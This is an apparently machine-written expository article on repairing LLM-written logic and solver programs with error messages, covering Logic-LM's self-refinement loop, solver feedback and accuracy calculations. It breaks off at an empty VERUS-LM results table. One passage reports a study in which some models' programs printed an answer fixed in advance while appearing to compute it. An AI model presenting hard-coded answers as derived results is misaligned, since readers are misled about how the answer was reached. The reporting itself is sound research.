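# Repairing formalizations with solver and interpreter error messages

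## How a question becomes a program that a solver runs

A large language model can answer a reasoning question by working through it in prose, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. It can also translate the question into a formal program, called a formalization, and have a solver run it. The solver is a separate tool, such as a theorem prover, a constraint solver or a Python interpreter. It is deterministic, so the same formalization gives the same result each time.

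The second method is appealing because, in the first, nothing forces a model's conclusion to follow from the steps it has written down. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a grade-school arithmetic problem on which the model's final answer was 0, a number that appears nowhere in its working. A solver does not make this mistake, but one stray bracket in its input makes it return an error message instead of an answer. Many systems pass that message back to the model and ask for a rewrite, up to a fixed number of rounds. A well-known example of this repair loop is the "self-refinement" step of Logic-LM, which Pan, Albalak and colleagues introduced in *LOGIC-LM* (2023).

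### The three stages

Logic-LM has three stages: translation, solving, and interpreting the result. The translation prompt explains the grammar of the target language and shows a few worked examples, with each formula next to the sentence it translates. The model then formalizes the new question in the same layout, and the solver runs the formalization. A result interpreter turns the solver's output into an answer, mostly by fixed rules. On true-or-false questions, "entailment" becomes true, "contradiction" becomes false, and "contingent" becomes unknown. On puzzles about the order of objects, the solver lists every arrangement that fits, and a rule checks which multiple-choice option appears in the list.

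Here is a question small enough to follow all the way through: "No young person teaches. Rose is young. Does Rose teach?" It is an illustration, adapted from a sentence that Kirtania, Gupta and Radhakrishna (2024), in *LOGIC-LM++*, take from a longer problem in FOLIO, an expert-written set of logic questions. A correct formalization in first-order logic has two premises and a conclusion to test:

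```
Premise:     ∀x (Young(x) → ¬Teaches(x))
Premise:     Young(rose)
Conclusion:  Teaches(rose)
```

Young and Teaches are predicates, which are properties that a thing may or may not have. The lowercase name rose is a constant that stands for one individual, and x is a variable that stands for anyone. ∀x means "for every x", the arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". So the top line means "for every x, if x is young, then x does not teach".

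The usual tool for such formulas is Prover9, an automated theorem prover. It first rewrites each formula as a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold, so the top line becomes "x is not young, or x does not teach". Then it looks for contradictions. If Rose teaches, the rewritten line implies that she is not young, which contradicts the second premise, that she is young. The premises therefore entail that Rose does not teach, and the verdict on the conclusion is "false".

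Without the line about Rose's age, neither "Rose teaches" nor its opposite would lead to a contradiction, so the verdict would be "unknown". FOLIO allows that third verdict because it makes an open-world assumption, under which a statement doesn't count as false just because the premises don't settle it.

### The target languages

First-order logic is one of several languages a model can translate a question into. The table lists the main ones. The circuit and book examples come from Pan and colleagues, and the car example comes from Lyu and colleagues.

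| Target language | What the model writes | Typical tool | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic program | Facts, if-then rules and a query | Pyke, clingo | Complete(Circuit, True) ∧ Has(Circuit, LightBulb) → Glowing(LightBulb, True) |
| First-order logic | Premises and a conclusion, with quantifiers such as ∀ | Prover9 | ∀x (Young(x) → ¬Teaches(x)) |
| Constraint problem | Variables, their possible values and the conditions on them | python-constraint, Z3 | blue_book > yellow_book |
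| Python | Steps that compute the answer | Python interpreter | cars = 3 + 2 |

Pyke chains rules together, either forwards from known facts until it reaches the query or backwards from the query. The answer-set solver clingo replaces the variables in the rules with concrete objects, then searches for a solution. Both kinds of logic program are more restricted than first-order logic. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (Beiser, Penz and Musliu, 2025) left them out of its tests on FOLIO because FOLIO's sentences are effectively impossible to encode in standard logic programming. Z3 supports the widest range of data types, since its constraints can mix logic with numbers, lists and strings.

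Python is usually imperative, so the model has to write out the steps of the solution itself. The other three languages are declarative, meaning that the program states the conditions on a solution and the solver finds one. In *PAL* (2022), an early system that used Python, the interpreter does the arithmetic, but the model still has to specify what to compute and in what order. This causes no trouble when the problem is to add two cars to three. Errors are more likely when a word problem amounts to a system of equations, because the model must do the algebra before it can write the program. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *SATLM* that such programs often manipulate the equations incorrectly. They had the model write only the equations and used Z3 to solve them.

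The choice of language also affects how often the model translates correctly. Beiser and colleagues ran seven models on two sets of synthetic logic questions. Averaged over models and prompts, answers were right 65% of the time with ordinary first-order notation, 60% with the formula syntax of the Python library NLTK, 54% with answer-set programs and 46% with Pyke. Prover9 solved the problems in both of the first two notations, so only the spelling of the formulas differed. The standard errors are almost three points, so the five-point gap between these two notations is weak evidence of a real difference.

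### What the solver can return

A syntax error means that the solver has rejected the formalization. The term here covers undeclared names and type errors as well as misplaced brackets. In *LINC*, Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) found such errors in 13% of GPT-4's translations of FOLIO questions, 24% of GPT-3.5's and 38% of those from StarCoder+, a much smaller open model. The most common error was using a symbol in two incompatible roles, as when Summer is a property in Summer(July4) but a thing in Loves(Alex, Summer). Newer models still make syntax errors. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) report that many of Qwen3.8-27B's Z3 programs crashed because they called functions that Z3 does not have.

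The solver can also run out of time, but this is rare on the logic datasets common in this literature. Beiser and colleagues never saw a computation exceed 60 seconds.

Then there are two outcomes in which the formalization is well-formed and the solver still finds something wrong with it. Constraints are unsatisfiable when no assignment of values can meet them together. Ye and colleagues give this pair:

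```
x = y + 1
y = x + 1
```

Putting the second line into the first yields x = x + 2, which no number satisfies. Constraints are ambiguous when they allow several solutions although the question expects one answer:

```
x = y + 1
x > 0
```

Here x = 1 with y = 0 fits, and so does x = 2 with y = 1. Ye and colleagues' definition of an answer shows why this matters. Write Φ for the constraints, V for their variables and Q for the quantity the question asks about. The answer is the value a for which

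∀V (Φ ⇒ Q = a)

holds; in words, Q must equal a in every solution. If the question asks for x, the two lines above supply no such value. (If it asks for x − y, they do: the difference is always 1.)

A Python interpreter gives neither of these signals. It detects only execution errors, so a program that omits one of the question's conditions can still run to the end and print a number. Prover9's "unknown" doesn't reliably signal an error either, because it is a legitimate answer on an open-world dataset.

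### Two guarantees, of which the solver supplies one

An answer from this pipeline is right if it follows from the program and the program means the same thing as the question.

The solver ensures that the answer follows from the constraints, as long as the last stage accepts only what holds in every solution. Barring bugs, any solution that Z3 returns satisfies the constraints, and the solver can write out a proof that the answer follows from them. Nothing in the three stages ensures that the constraints match the question. In the papers that introduced these systems, Pan and colleagues call the reasoning faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct", and Olausson and colleagues claim correct deductions only with respect to the formulas that the model has written.

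In one of the failures that Pan and colleagues print, a puzzle about five golfers, a single reversed sign makes the program wrong. Dan finished second and above Eve, Eve above Amy, and Amy above Eli. The places run from 1 for first to 5 for last, so "Dan finished above Eve" should become Dan < Eve, but GPT-4 wrote Dan > Eve. Each line is well-formed and the constraints do not conflict, so the solver had nothing to reject. Worked through by hand, the correct constraints allow only one order, with Eve third. The mistaken ones allow three orders, all with Eve first, which rules out the right answer. Amy is third in two of these orders and Rob in one, so the program does not determine who finished third. Logic-LM could still answer because its rule checks only whether an option appears in the solver's list, and the answer it gave was wrong.

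A translation can also fail by leaving out facts that any reader would assume. Olausson and colleagues describe a question with the premises that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. The formalization never stated that Harry is a person, so Prover9 returned "uncertain" on whether he gained knowledge. That answer was correct for the formulas but wrong for the original question. Adding what seems obvious is also risky. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found that formalizations could introduce assumptions that the legal text did not support.

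Mathematicians who translate theorems into the proof language Lean have the same problem. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three versions of one textbook theorem. Lean accepts all three, but only one is faithful. Another is false, and the third is trivially true and unrelated to the theorem. For this reason, *MathAtlas* (2026), a benchmark for such translations, counts a statement as correct only if it compiles and keeps the meaning of its source.

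### Reading the program as the explanation

The distinction matters most to a person who reads the program to learn why the system gave its answer. Lyu and colleagues present the method's main attraction as faithfulness. Running the program produces the answer, so the program faithfully explains how the answer came about, whereas prose steps may not. In a footnote, they add that they do not claim the translation itself is interpretable, and that a faithful explanation can lie behind a wrong answer. The golf program misdescribes the tournament, but it shows exactly why the system could not reach the right answer. A reader can find the error in a minute by comparing the program with the puzzle line by line, but a reader who trusts the translation because a solver produced the answer will not make that comparison.

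Amonkar and colleagues examined 2,000 outputs on scheduling, planning and logic puzzles from three models that reason at length before writing the program. In 85% of cases, the model started solving the problem during that reasoning, trying values and ruling them out, often until it reached a full answer. Most programs then computed the answer afresh. But 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran, or 9%, reused decisions from the reasoning, and 47 of these printed an answer without computing it. For those 47, the solver's usual guarantee that the answer follows from the program is meaningless, because the answer was already written into the program.

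Scoring by output does not expose programs that only print an answer from the preliminary reasoning. When that reasoning was right, all 26 of the printed answers that could be compared passed. When it was wrong, none of 19 did, whereas 32% of the programs that ran a search still reached a correct result. The frequency of such programs is not cause for much alarm, because 40 of the 47 came from one model on one dataset, in Python, and the labels rest on another language model's judgement, though it agreed well with small reference samples. Still, anyone relying on the program as an explanation needs to check that it searches for its answer.

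### Executable rate and execution accuracy

Researchers track the two ways of failing with two numbers. The executable rate is the share of formalizations that run without an error. Execution accuracy is the share of right answers among those that run. Suppose that a model formalizes 100 questions, that 80 of the programs run, and that 60 of those give the right answer. The executable rate is 80/100, or 80%, and the execution accuracy is 60/80, or 75%. Their product is the share of all questions that the solver answered correctly:

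0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60

If a repair loop then gets 10 more programs to run, 5 of them with the right answer, the executable rate rises to 90%. Execution accuracy falls to 65/90, about 72%, because the repaired programs are right less often than those that already ran. The product of the two rates still rises, to 65%. Execution accuracy can therefore drop after repair even when more questions are answered correctly overall.

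Published accuracies often include answers that did not come from the solver. When no formalization runs, Logic-LM falls back on chain-of-thought prompting. On AR-LSAT, a set of questions from the American law-school admission test, 32.6% of GPT-4's formalizations ran before any repair, and 60.0% of those gave the right answer. The solver therefore answered just under 20% of all the questions correctly. Pan and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 43%, so the fallback supplied more than half of the right answers.

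Execution accuracy is also a loose measure of whether a program captures a question's meaning, although Pan and colleagues use it as one. FOLIO has three possible answers, so a random guess is right about a third of the time, and a program that misstates the question can produce the right label by luck. The labels also have faults. Olausson and colleagues found errors in 22 of the 204 FOLIO questions they had meant to use, and dropped those questions.

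## The repair loop step by step

*Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the syntax check behind repair loops as the most widely adopted way to verify a formalization. Logic-LM's version of the loop fits in a few lines:

```
F = translate(question)
for round = 0, 1, ..., N:
    result = run(F)
    if result is not an error:
        return interpret(result)
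    if round < N:
        F = rewrite(F, error message, demonstrations)
return chain_of_thought(question)
```

N is the maximum number of rewrites, and Pan and colleagues tried up to three on FOLIO. Only an execution error triggers a rewrite. The rewrite prompt contains the failed formalization, the solver's message and a set of demonstrations that pair common errors with their fixes. Pan and colleagues do not list the original question as part of this prompt, but much of it should reach the model anyway because Logic-LM's format puts each formula next to the sentence it translates.

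The loop ends as soon as a version runs, and that version's output is the answer. Pan and colleagues use chain-of-thought prompting as the fallback, while Beiser and Penz (2025), in *Making LLMs Reason?*, describe a random guess. Guessing would give lower scores on any dataset where chain-of-thought prompting beats chance.

The loop revises a program only if it fails to run, so it did not correct the reversed sign in the golf program. Every program that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote for that dataset ran on the first attempt, so the loop changed none of them.

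Later systems keep this core and change the details. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026), which uses the proof assistant Isabelle, gives one round as an equation. Write Θ for the formalization and E(Θ) for the errors that Isabelle finds in it. If there are any, the next version is

Θ′ = LLM(p, Θ, E(Θ))

where p is the repair prompt. Whatever the model learns about the fault from outside has to come through E(Θ). That system also runs each proof attempt several times and takes a majority vote, because Isabelle can accept a formalization on one run and report a syntax error on the next. The usual assumption that a solver always gives the same result doesn't hold there.

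The equation includes only the latest failure. *MathlibLemma* (2026), a system that writes lemmas for Lean, instead keeps every failed version with its compiler messages, so the model can see which fixes it has already tried. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) allows five rounds, while *Know Your Limits* allows three and then marks the program as invalid, with no fallback.

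### Where the loop came from

Pan and colleagues took the idea from programming. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, had used a few worked examples to show models how to correct their own code. In a full round of their method, Self-Debugging, the model writes a program, explains it, and then gets feedback on whether the program is correct. The feedback can come from outside or from the model itself. Chen and colleagues allowed ten rounds, but most successful repairs took no more than three.

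They compared several kinds of feedback. The simplest is a single sentence stating whether the program is right or wrong. Unit-test feedback adds the results of running the program on inputs with known outputs. For explanation feedback, the model describes its code line by line in plain language. For trace feedback, the model works through the execution step by step itself, so the trace contains no information from a real run.

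One of their experiments used the Spider benchmark, in which the model is given a database and a question and must write a query in SQL. This task is close to formalization because the query translates the question into a formal language. The model had no unit tests. With explanation feedback, it first worked out how many columns the answer should have. Then it ran its query, looked at the first rows of the result, explained the query and compared the explanation with the question.

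In one example, the task is to find customers who have both "On Road" and "Shipped" as order status. Three successive queries ran, but only the third was correct. The first selected orders with either status. The second selected orders with both, and returned an empty table because a single order has only one status. The third listed the customers with each status and kept the names on both lists.

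The table gives accuracy on Spider in percent.

| Model | No debugging | Simple feedback | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 81.3 | 81.3 | 84.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4 | 73.2 | 73.4 | 73.6 |
| StarCoder | 64.7 | 64.9 | 64.9 |

Chen and colleagues summarize this as a gain of 2–3% from explanation, but only Codex gained that much. The other three models gained about one point or less, and two of them gained no more from explanation than from simple feedback. Codex improved most on the hardest questions, by 9%. Simple feedback did little because the model had to judge for itself whether a query was right, and usually couldn't.

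External feedback from unit tests made a much larger difference. When Codex translated C++ programs into Python, unit tests and explanation together raised its accuracy from 80.4% to 92.5%, compared with 83.9% at best without running the tests. On a set of short Python exercises, simple feedback without test runs lowered its accuracy from 61.4% to 57.6%, so the model must have broken some programs that were already right.

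Logic-LM avoids that kind of damage by taking its signal from an external tool. *MathAdv* (2026) found that general-purpose models could often explain what a piece of Lean code meant and still wrongly predict that it would not compile, which is another reason to leave the verdict to the tool. But Logic-LM also dropped the step of comparing the formalization with the question. Among the SQL faults that Codex repaired, 26% were wrong filter conditions, 17% were missing instructions to remove duplicates, and 14% were wrong links between tables. Queries with such faults generally run, so a loop triggered only by error messages would not repair them.

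### One repair, worked through

The question about Rose had the premise "No young person teaches". Suppose that the model closes a bracket too early:

```
Draft:       ∀x (Young(x)) → ¬Teaches(x)
Message:     variable x in Teaches(x) is not bound by a quantifier
Correction:  ∀x (Young(x) → ¬Teaches(x))
```

The message is made up for illustration. In the draft, "for every x" covers only Young(x), so no quantifier covers the x in Teaches(x). Moving the bracket so that "for every x" covers both gives the correct verdict, "false".

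The model could also clear the error by adding a second quantifier and writing ∀x (Young(x)) → ∀x (¬Teaches(x)). This binds every variable, but the formula now means "if everyone is young, nobody teaches". The premises don't establish that everyone is young, so the verdict is "unknown".

Prover9 would not have reported an error for the draft, because it treats an unbound variable as if "for every" stood in front of the whole formula. Under that reading, the verdict is again "unknown". To produce the error message, a system has to check for unbound variables before it calls the prover.

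Pan and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 translated "Subway has a rating greater than 9" as Rating(subway, y) ∧ y > 9. No quantifier binds y, and Logic-LM's grammar for first-order logic has no "greater than" sign, so binding y alone would not have fixed the formula. Their corrected version drops the number and uses a new predicate, GreaterThanNine(subway).

The most common first-order error is using one symbol with different numbers of arguments. If one premise contains Teaches(rose) and another contains Teaches(rose, maths), Teaches is a property in the first and a relation in the second. Olausson and colleagues most often met a version of this error in which the same name, such as Summer, is used both as a predicate and as a constant, which takes no arguments. To repair it, the model has to choose one form and change every formula that uses the other. If the error message mentions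 only one line, the model can easily change too few formulas.

### What the error messages contain

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) cites experiments in which models were poor at locating errors but repaired them well once given the location. A good error message should therefore show where the error is. Tools differ widely in how well their messages do this, even for an error as simple as an unrecognized name. The Lean message below comes from *Automated Formalization via Conceptual Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025), and the other entries give each tool's usual response.

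| Tool | Response to an unknown name | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Python | name 'cras' is not defined | Line, and in recent versions often the nearest known name |
| Z3, reading the standard text format SMT-LIB | unknown constant cras | Line and column |
| Lean | unknown identifier 'Function.Continuous' | Line and column |
| clingo | A note that the atom occurs in no rule head; the run continues | Line and columns |
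| Prover9, Pyke | Normally none | None |

Many systems write Z3 constraints through its Python library, so errors usually appear as Python exceptions with line numbers. This makes it easy to locate a call to a function that Z3 doesn't have, an error that Amonkar and colleagues saw often. Python's suggestion of a likely name is the closest any of these error messages comes to offering a fix.

Prover9 doesn't require predicates to be declared. If the model misspells one and writes Teachs(rose), the prover treats it as a new predicate that occurs in no other formula. It then returns "unknown" rather than an error, so the repair loop never starts. Such slips are easy to overlook. One of the worked examples in Logic-LM's translation prompt, as printed in the paper, declares a predicate Quiet and then states the fact Quite(Anne, True).

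The conversion steps before Prover9 can also make an error message less clear. Beiser and colleagues wrote a parser that converts ordinary logical notation into the syntax of the Python library NLTK, which then calls Prover9. The parser, NLTK and Prover9 can each reject a formula, but an error from NLTK or Prover9 may refer to converted text that the model has never seen.

clingo is stricter than Prover9 about variables. Take the rule "anyone who is not young teaches":

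```
teaches(X) :- not young(X).
```

clingo rejects it because nothing in the rule limits which objects X may stand for. The message prints the rule and marks X as "unsafe". This locates the fault exactly, but a model needs to know what "unsafe" means in this language before it can add the missing condition, such as person(X).

Missing punctuation is harder to locate in any language. A parser can report only where it could no longer continue, which may be some distance after the omission. This hardly matters when a single bracket is missing, but when several omissions are close together, the first error message may result from a combination of them.

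### Where the loop stalls

Lean's error messages show exactly where an error is but often don't help fix it. In the example from the table, a model trying to state that a function is continuous invented the name Function.Continuous. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, calls the property Continuous. In another case from the same work, the model wrote Group.index for the index of a subgroup, and Lean reported an unknown constant. A model that writes Solvable for a solvable group has the same problem, since Mathlib's name is IsSolvable. In each case the message identifies the bad name but gives no hint of the right one. The model can only guess again, and a few wrong guesses use up the repair rounds.

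Recent Lean systems let the model look up names, since more repair rounds won't supply a name it doesn't know. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) gives its agent one tool to check whether a name exists in Mathlib and another to find valid names close to a wrong one. In its sample run, the agent looked up Polynomial.IsConstant after a compilation, and the patched theorem avoided that name by requiring the polynomial's degree to be nonzero. *MathForm* (2026) passes the compilation error to a model that plans up to three library searches before the next attempt. Invented lemma names remain a problem for the Lean system *AIProver* (October 2026), whose prompt lists them first among three mistakes that account for most of its failures.

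Poor error messages can also make repair harder. Ishimizu, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Syntax Error Repair for Discrete Controller Synthesis using Large Language Model*, studied a specialist language for modelling control systems. Its compiler returns messages such as "dot expected", which are often opaque or misleading about where the fault lies. They planted 71 errors (32 in spelling and 39 in grammar) in eight models that had compiled correctly, and had GPT-4.1 repair them, with up to four attempts at a grammar error. An isolated error in otherwise clean code was usually easy to repair, but the loop failed every time when several commas were missing from consecutive lines.

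Repeated attempts also did harm. When an error persisted, GPT-4.1 began to rewrite lines that had been correct. In one case it changed

```
Team(ID=0) = Arrival
```

to

```
Team[ID=0] = Arrival
```

which the compiler rejects. The next message may then concern an error that the loop itself created. Ishimizu and colleagues suggest explicit limits on what the model may edit, but they did not test this.

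The demonstrations in Logic-LM's prompt ought to make up for bad error messages. Ishimizu and colleagues compared a bare instruction with a prompt that also contained the grammar rules, a complete example model and typical errors with their corrections. On grammar errors, the fuller prompt raised the F1 score for successful correction from 0.54 to 0.72. F1 combines precision, roughly the share of edits that were right, with recall, the share of errors that the model fixed. The fuller prompt mainly prevented bad edits, raising precision from 52% to 82% but recall only from 57% to 64%.

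It did not help on the model with the most grammar errors, twelve, where recall fell from 64% to 50%. This may be weak evidence that examples can distract a language model from the error it is fixing, but twelve errors are few and the comparison changed several parts of the prompt at once. The effect of examples also depends on the language model. Chen and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 followed worked examples less closely than Codex did, and offered this as one explanation for GPT-4's poor results on SQL.

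### Which errors models still make

The two studies by Beiser and his co-authors both ran without a repair loop, so they show what a loop would have to repair. In the earlier study, Beiser and Penz switched off Logic-LM's repair step so that differences in the clarity of solvers' messages would not affect the comparison. They tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model, with programs for clingo and Pyke.

One typical error in clingo concerned negation. In clingo, "not p" means that nothing establishes p, while "-p" means that p is definitely false. GPT-4o-mini combined them into -not(spicy(X)), which clingo doesn't allow. In Pyke, it wrote a plain fact as a rule. Each error is a confusion about a particular language, so showing the correct form is a natural remedy.

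Prompts with meaningful names and explanatory comments usually helped, but their effect on syntax was uneven. On the ProofWriter questions, Beiser and Penz found that 90% of the clingo programs ran when the example in the prompt included such comments. With predicates named only p1, p2 and so on, 95% ran, but only 52% of those programs gave the right answer, compared with 77% of the commented ones.

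With GPT-4o-mini and Logic-LM's original input format, every program ran on the PrOntoQA dataset, but none of 600 ran on ProofWriter. The ProofWriter failures look more like one systematic mismatch between the model's output and the expected format than 600 separate mistakes. Someone who reads a few of the error messages could probably fix the mismatch once, in the prompt or the parser, with far less work than repairing each question's program separately.

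In the larger study, which tested seven models, accuracy depended on the pairing of model and language. Llama-8B answered 52% of the questions correctly on average with first-order logic but only 7% with clingo's language. DeepSeek-32B did slightly better with clingo's language, at 64% compared with 61%. For a model like Llama-8B, it makes sense to try changing the language before building a repair loop.

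A program can fail to parse because the model reached its output limit, even if it made no grammar mistakes. Beiser and colleagues first limited each model's output to 2,048 tokens (word fragments). Under that limit, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, averaged 21% with first-order logic. With ten times as many tokens, it averaged 85%. The most likely explanation is that the lower limit often cut it off before it finished the program. A parser would report an unexpected end of input, and a rewrite under the same limit could easily be cut off too.

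A repair loop removes some of these errors, and how many depends heavily on the model. In *Know Your Limits*, the models wrote solver code for legal questions and all received the same kind of feedback. After three rounds of repair, none of Claude's code was still invalid, compared with 6% for GPT, 16% for Qwen, 24% for DeepSeek and 29% for Llama. Besides syntax errors, these figures count replies without any code and programs whose premises contradicted each other.

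*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* attributes most syntax errors to missing brackets and type clashes, and uses a language model to correct them. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) first use a script instead of a model to correct purely mechanical faults, such as a missing Python import or a wrong header in DIMACS, the plain-text format that many logic solvers read. The model then receives the faulty formula and the error message, and may reply that no correction is necessary. The script runs again after each correction.

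Bortolotti and colleagues also classify the formulas that run, by comparing the situations they permit with those an expert's formula permits. In their example, a self-driving car must move forward if the light is green and the road is clear. An "equal" formula permits exactly the same situations as the expert's. A "strict" formula wrongly excludes some of them. For example, "if the light is green, the car moves forward" forbids the car to wait at a green light when the road is blocked. A "permissive" formula allows situations that the rule forbids, as when the model leaves the rule out. An "incomparable" formula does both. For example, the reversed rule, "if the car moves forward, the light is green and the road is clear", allows the car to stand still at a green light on a clear road and forbids it to move in any other conditions. All of these formulas are well-formed, and a solver accepts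 them without a message.

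## How much accuracy repair adds

In 2023, Pan and colleagues compared Logic-LM's formalizations before and after repair on five datasets, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. PrOntoQA and ProofWriter contain synthetic deduction questions, and LogicalDeduction contains ordering puzzles such as the one about the golfers. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Dataset | GPT-3.5 executable rate | GPT-3.5 execution accuracy | GPT-4 executable rate | GPT-4 execution accuracy |
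|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 99.4 → 100.0 | 84.9 → 85.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 83.2 → 83.2 |
| ProofWriter | 87.3 → 95.6 | 73.6 → 74.1 | 99.0 → 99.0 | 79.6 → 79.6 |
| FOLIO | 66.7 → 84.3 | 61.8 → 64.3 | 79.9 → 85.8 | 80.4 → 79.9 |
| LogicalDeduction | 100.0 → 100.0 | 62.0 → 62.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 87.6 → 87.6 |
| AR-LSAT | 11.3 → 21.8 | 57.7 → 60.3 | 32.6 → 39.8 | 60.0 → 58.8 |

The executable rate rose by an average of 5.01 points across the ten model-dataset pairs, and five pairs account for nearly all of the gain. In three pairs, every program ran before repair. On ProofWriter, about six of GPT-4's programs didn't run, and the repair loop fixed none of them.

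Logic-LM's main results table reports accuracy without repair; Pan and colleagues label it "without self-refinement". When a program failed in these runs, the system went straight to chain-of-thought prompting (CoT).

| Dataset | GPT-3.5, CoT | GPT-3.5, Logic-LM | GPT-4, CoT | GPT-4, Logic-LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 83.0 | 85.0 | 98.8 | 83.2 |
| ProofWriter | 48.3 | 71.5 | 68.1 | 79.7 |
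| FOLIO | 57.8 | 61.3 | 70.6 | 78.9 |
| LogicalDeduction | 48.3 | 62.0 | 75.3 | 87.6 |
| AR-LSAT | 22.5 | 25.5 | 35.1 | 43.0 |

Without any repair, Logic-LM's combination of translation, solver and fallback beat chain-of-thought prompting by about 9 points with GPT-3.5 and 5 points with GPT-4, averaged over the datasets. On PrOntoQA, GPT-4 scored more than 15 points lower with the solver than without it. A repair loop could not have helped there because every program ran without errors.

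### The accuracy of the repaired programs

Execution accuracy after repair mixes the repaired programs with those that ran from the start. The published figures are enough to separate them. Write r for the executable rate and a for execution accuracy, with 0 for "before repair" and 1 for "after". The solver answers a share r0·a0 of all questions correctly before repair and r1·a1 afterwards. Logic-LM's loop leaves a program alone once it runs, so the earlier right answers are all still there, and the whole difference comes from repaired programs. Dividing by the share of programs repaired gives their accuracy:

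(r1·a1 − r0·a0) / (r1 − r0)

For GPT-4 on FOLIO this is

(0.858 × 0.799 − 0.799 × 0.804) / (0.858 − 0.799) = 0.0431 / 0.059 ≈ 73%

(The number 0.799 appears twice by coincidence: it is the executable rate before repair and the execution accuracy after it.) For GPT-4 on AR-LSAT:

(0.398 × 0.588 − 0.326 × 0.600) / (0.398 − 0.326) = 0.0384 / 0.072 ≈ 53%

The next table adds GPT-3.5. The last two columns are calculations from rounded percentages, and Pan and colleagues do not report them.

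| Model and dataset | Accuracy of programs that ran at once | Accuracy of repaired programs | Number repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, FOLIO | 80% | 73% | about 12 |
| GPT-4, AR-LSAT | 60% | 53% | about 17 |
| GPT-3.5, FOLIO | 62% | 74% | about 36 |
| GPT-3.5, ProofWriter | 74% | 79% | about 50 |
| GPT-3.5, AR-LSAT | 58% | 63% | about 24 |

Rounding alone can change the figure for GPT-4 on FOLIO by a point or two. On PrOntoQA, where GPT-3.5 repaired only about three programs, the formula gives an impossible 102%.

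The small counts add more uncertainty to these figures than the rounding does. GPT-4's 73% on FOLIO means about 9 right out of 12, which has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 43% to 95%. So these figures don't establish that GPT-4's repaired programs were worse than its other programs. GPT-3.5's repaired programs were, if anything, better than those that ran without repair. One possible reason is that GPT-3.5, the weaker model, made simple mistakes on easy and hard questions alike, while GPT-4 mostly failed on questions that were hard to formalize.

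### What repair gains over the fallback

A repaired program that gives the right answer adds nothing if the fallback would have given the right answer too. The net gain in overall accuracy is therefore

(r1 − r0) × (accuracy of repaired programs − accuracy of the fallback on the same questions)

Pan and colleagues don't report chain-of-thought accuracy on the questions whose programs the loop repaired, so this estimate uses chain-of-thought accuracy on the whole dataset instead. With GPT-4 on FOLIO, the loop repaired 5.9% of the programs, and 73% of those were right, compared with 71% for chain-of-thought prompting. The net gain from repair is about 0.15 points, or less than one question out of 204. On AR-LSAT, the loop repaired 7.2% of the programs and the difference in accuracy was about 18 points, so the net gain is about 1.3 points.

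This stand-in could underestimate the gain from repair, because the rejected questions may be harder than average. If they are, the fallback would do worse on them than on the whole dataset.

This can be checked against the main results table, where GPT-4's 78.92% on FOLIO corresponds to 161 right answers. The solver supplied 131 of them, because 163 programs ran and 80.4% of those were right. Chain-of-thought prompting must have supplied the other 30, out of the 41 questions whose programs failed. That is 73%, slightly better than its score on the full dataset, so those 41 questions were no harder for it than the rest.

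The table below gives the net gain under both assumptions. These are again calculations from rounded figures.

| Model and dataset | CoT on all questions | Net gain, in points | CoT on rejected questions | Net gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, FOLIO | 71% | 0.15 | 73% | 0.0 |
| GPT-4, AR-LSAT | 35% | 1.3 | 35% | 1.3 |
| GPT-3.5, FOLIO | 58% | 2.8 | 60% | 2.4 |
| GPT-3.5, ProofWriter | 48% | 2.6 | 57% | 1.9 |
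| GPT-3.5, AR-LSAT | 23% | 4.3 | 21% | 4.4 |

Repair helped most with GPT-3.5 on AR-LSAT. Random guessing gets 20% of the five-option questions right, and chain-of-thought prompting barely beat that, so almost any program that captured some of a question's meaning improved on the fallback.

The effect of repair is still somewhat uncertain, because the loop repaired only some of the rejected programs, probably the easier ones. With GPT-4 on FOLIO, chain-of-thought prompting got 11 of the 41 rejected questions wrong. If all 11 were among the 12 that the loop repaired, repair gained about eight questions, and if none were, it lost about three. Overall accuracy could therefore have fallen by as much as 1.5 points or risen by as much as 4.

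### Why accuracy levels off

Pan and colleagues also tracked the loop on FOLIO over zero to three rounds of rewrites. The executable rate rose with every round, while accuracy tended to level off after the early gains. They attribute this to the error messages, which help make a program valid but don't guarantee that it represents the problem correctly. They suggest adding a module that judges whether a formalization is accurate, but leave it to future work.

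The net-gain formula gives another reason, which applies to any system with a fallback. Suppose a third round gets five more programs out of 100 to run, and three of them are right. If the fallback would also have answered three of those five questions correctly, the executable rate rises by five points but overall accuracy doesn't change. Later rounds are more likely to have this result because the programs still failing by then are the ones that earlier messages didn't help to fix.

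### A later ablation: VERUS-LM

*VERUS-LM* (Callewaert, Vandevelde and Vennekens, 2025) measured repair on the same five datasets with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The system translates the background information into a typed extension of first-order logic and keeps it separate from the question, so that several questions can share one formalization. A code checker produces detailed error descriptions for syntax repair. A further step checks the formalization for contradictions and prompts the model to resolve them.

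VERUS-LM has no fallback, so a question whose program never runs counts as wrong. Callewaert and colleagues count a contradictory formalization as one that doesn't run. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Executable rate, before → after syntax repair | Execution accuracy, before → after syntax repair | All questions right, no repair | With syntax repair | With contradiction repair too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
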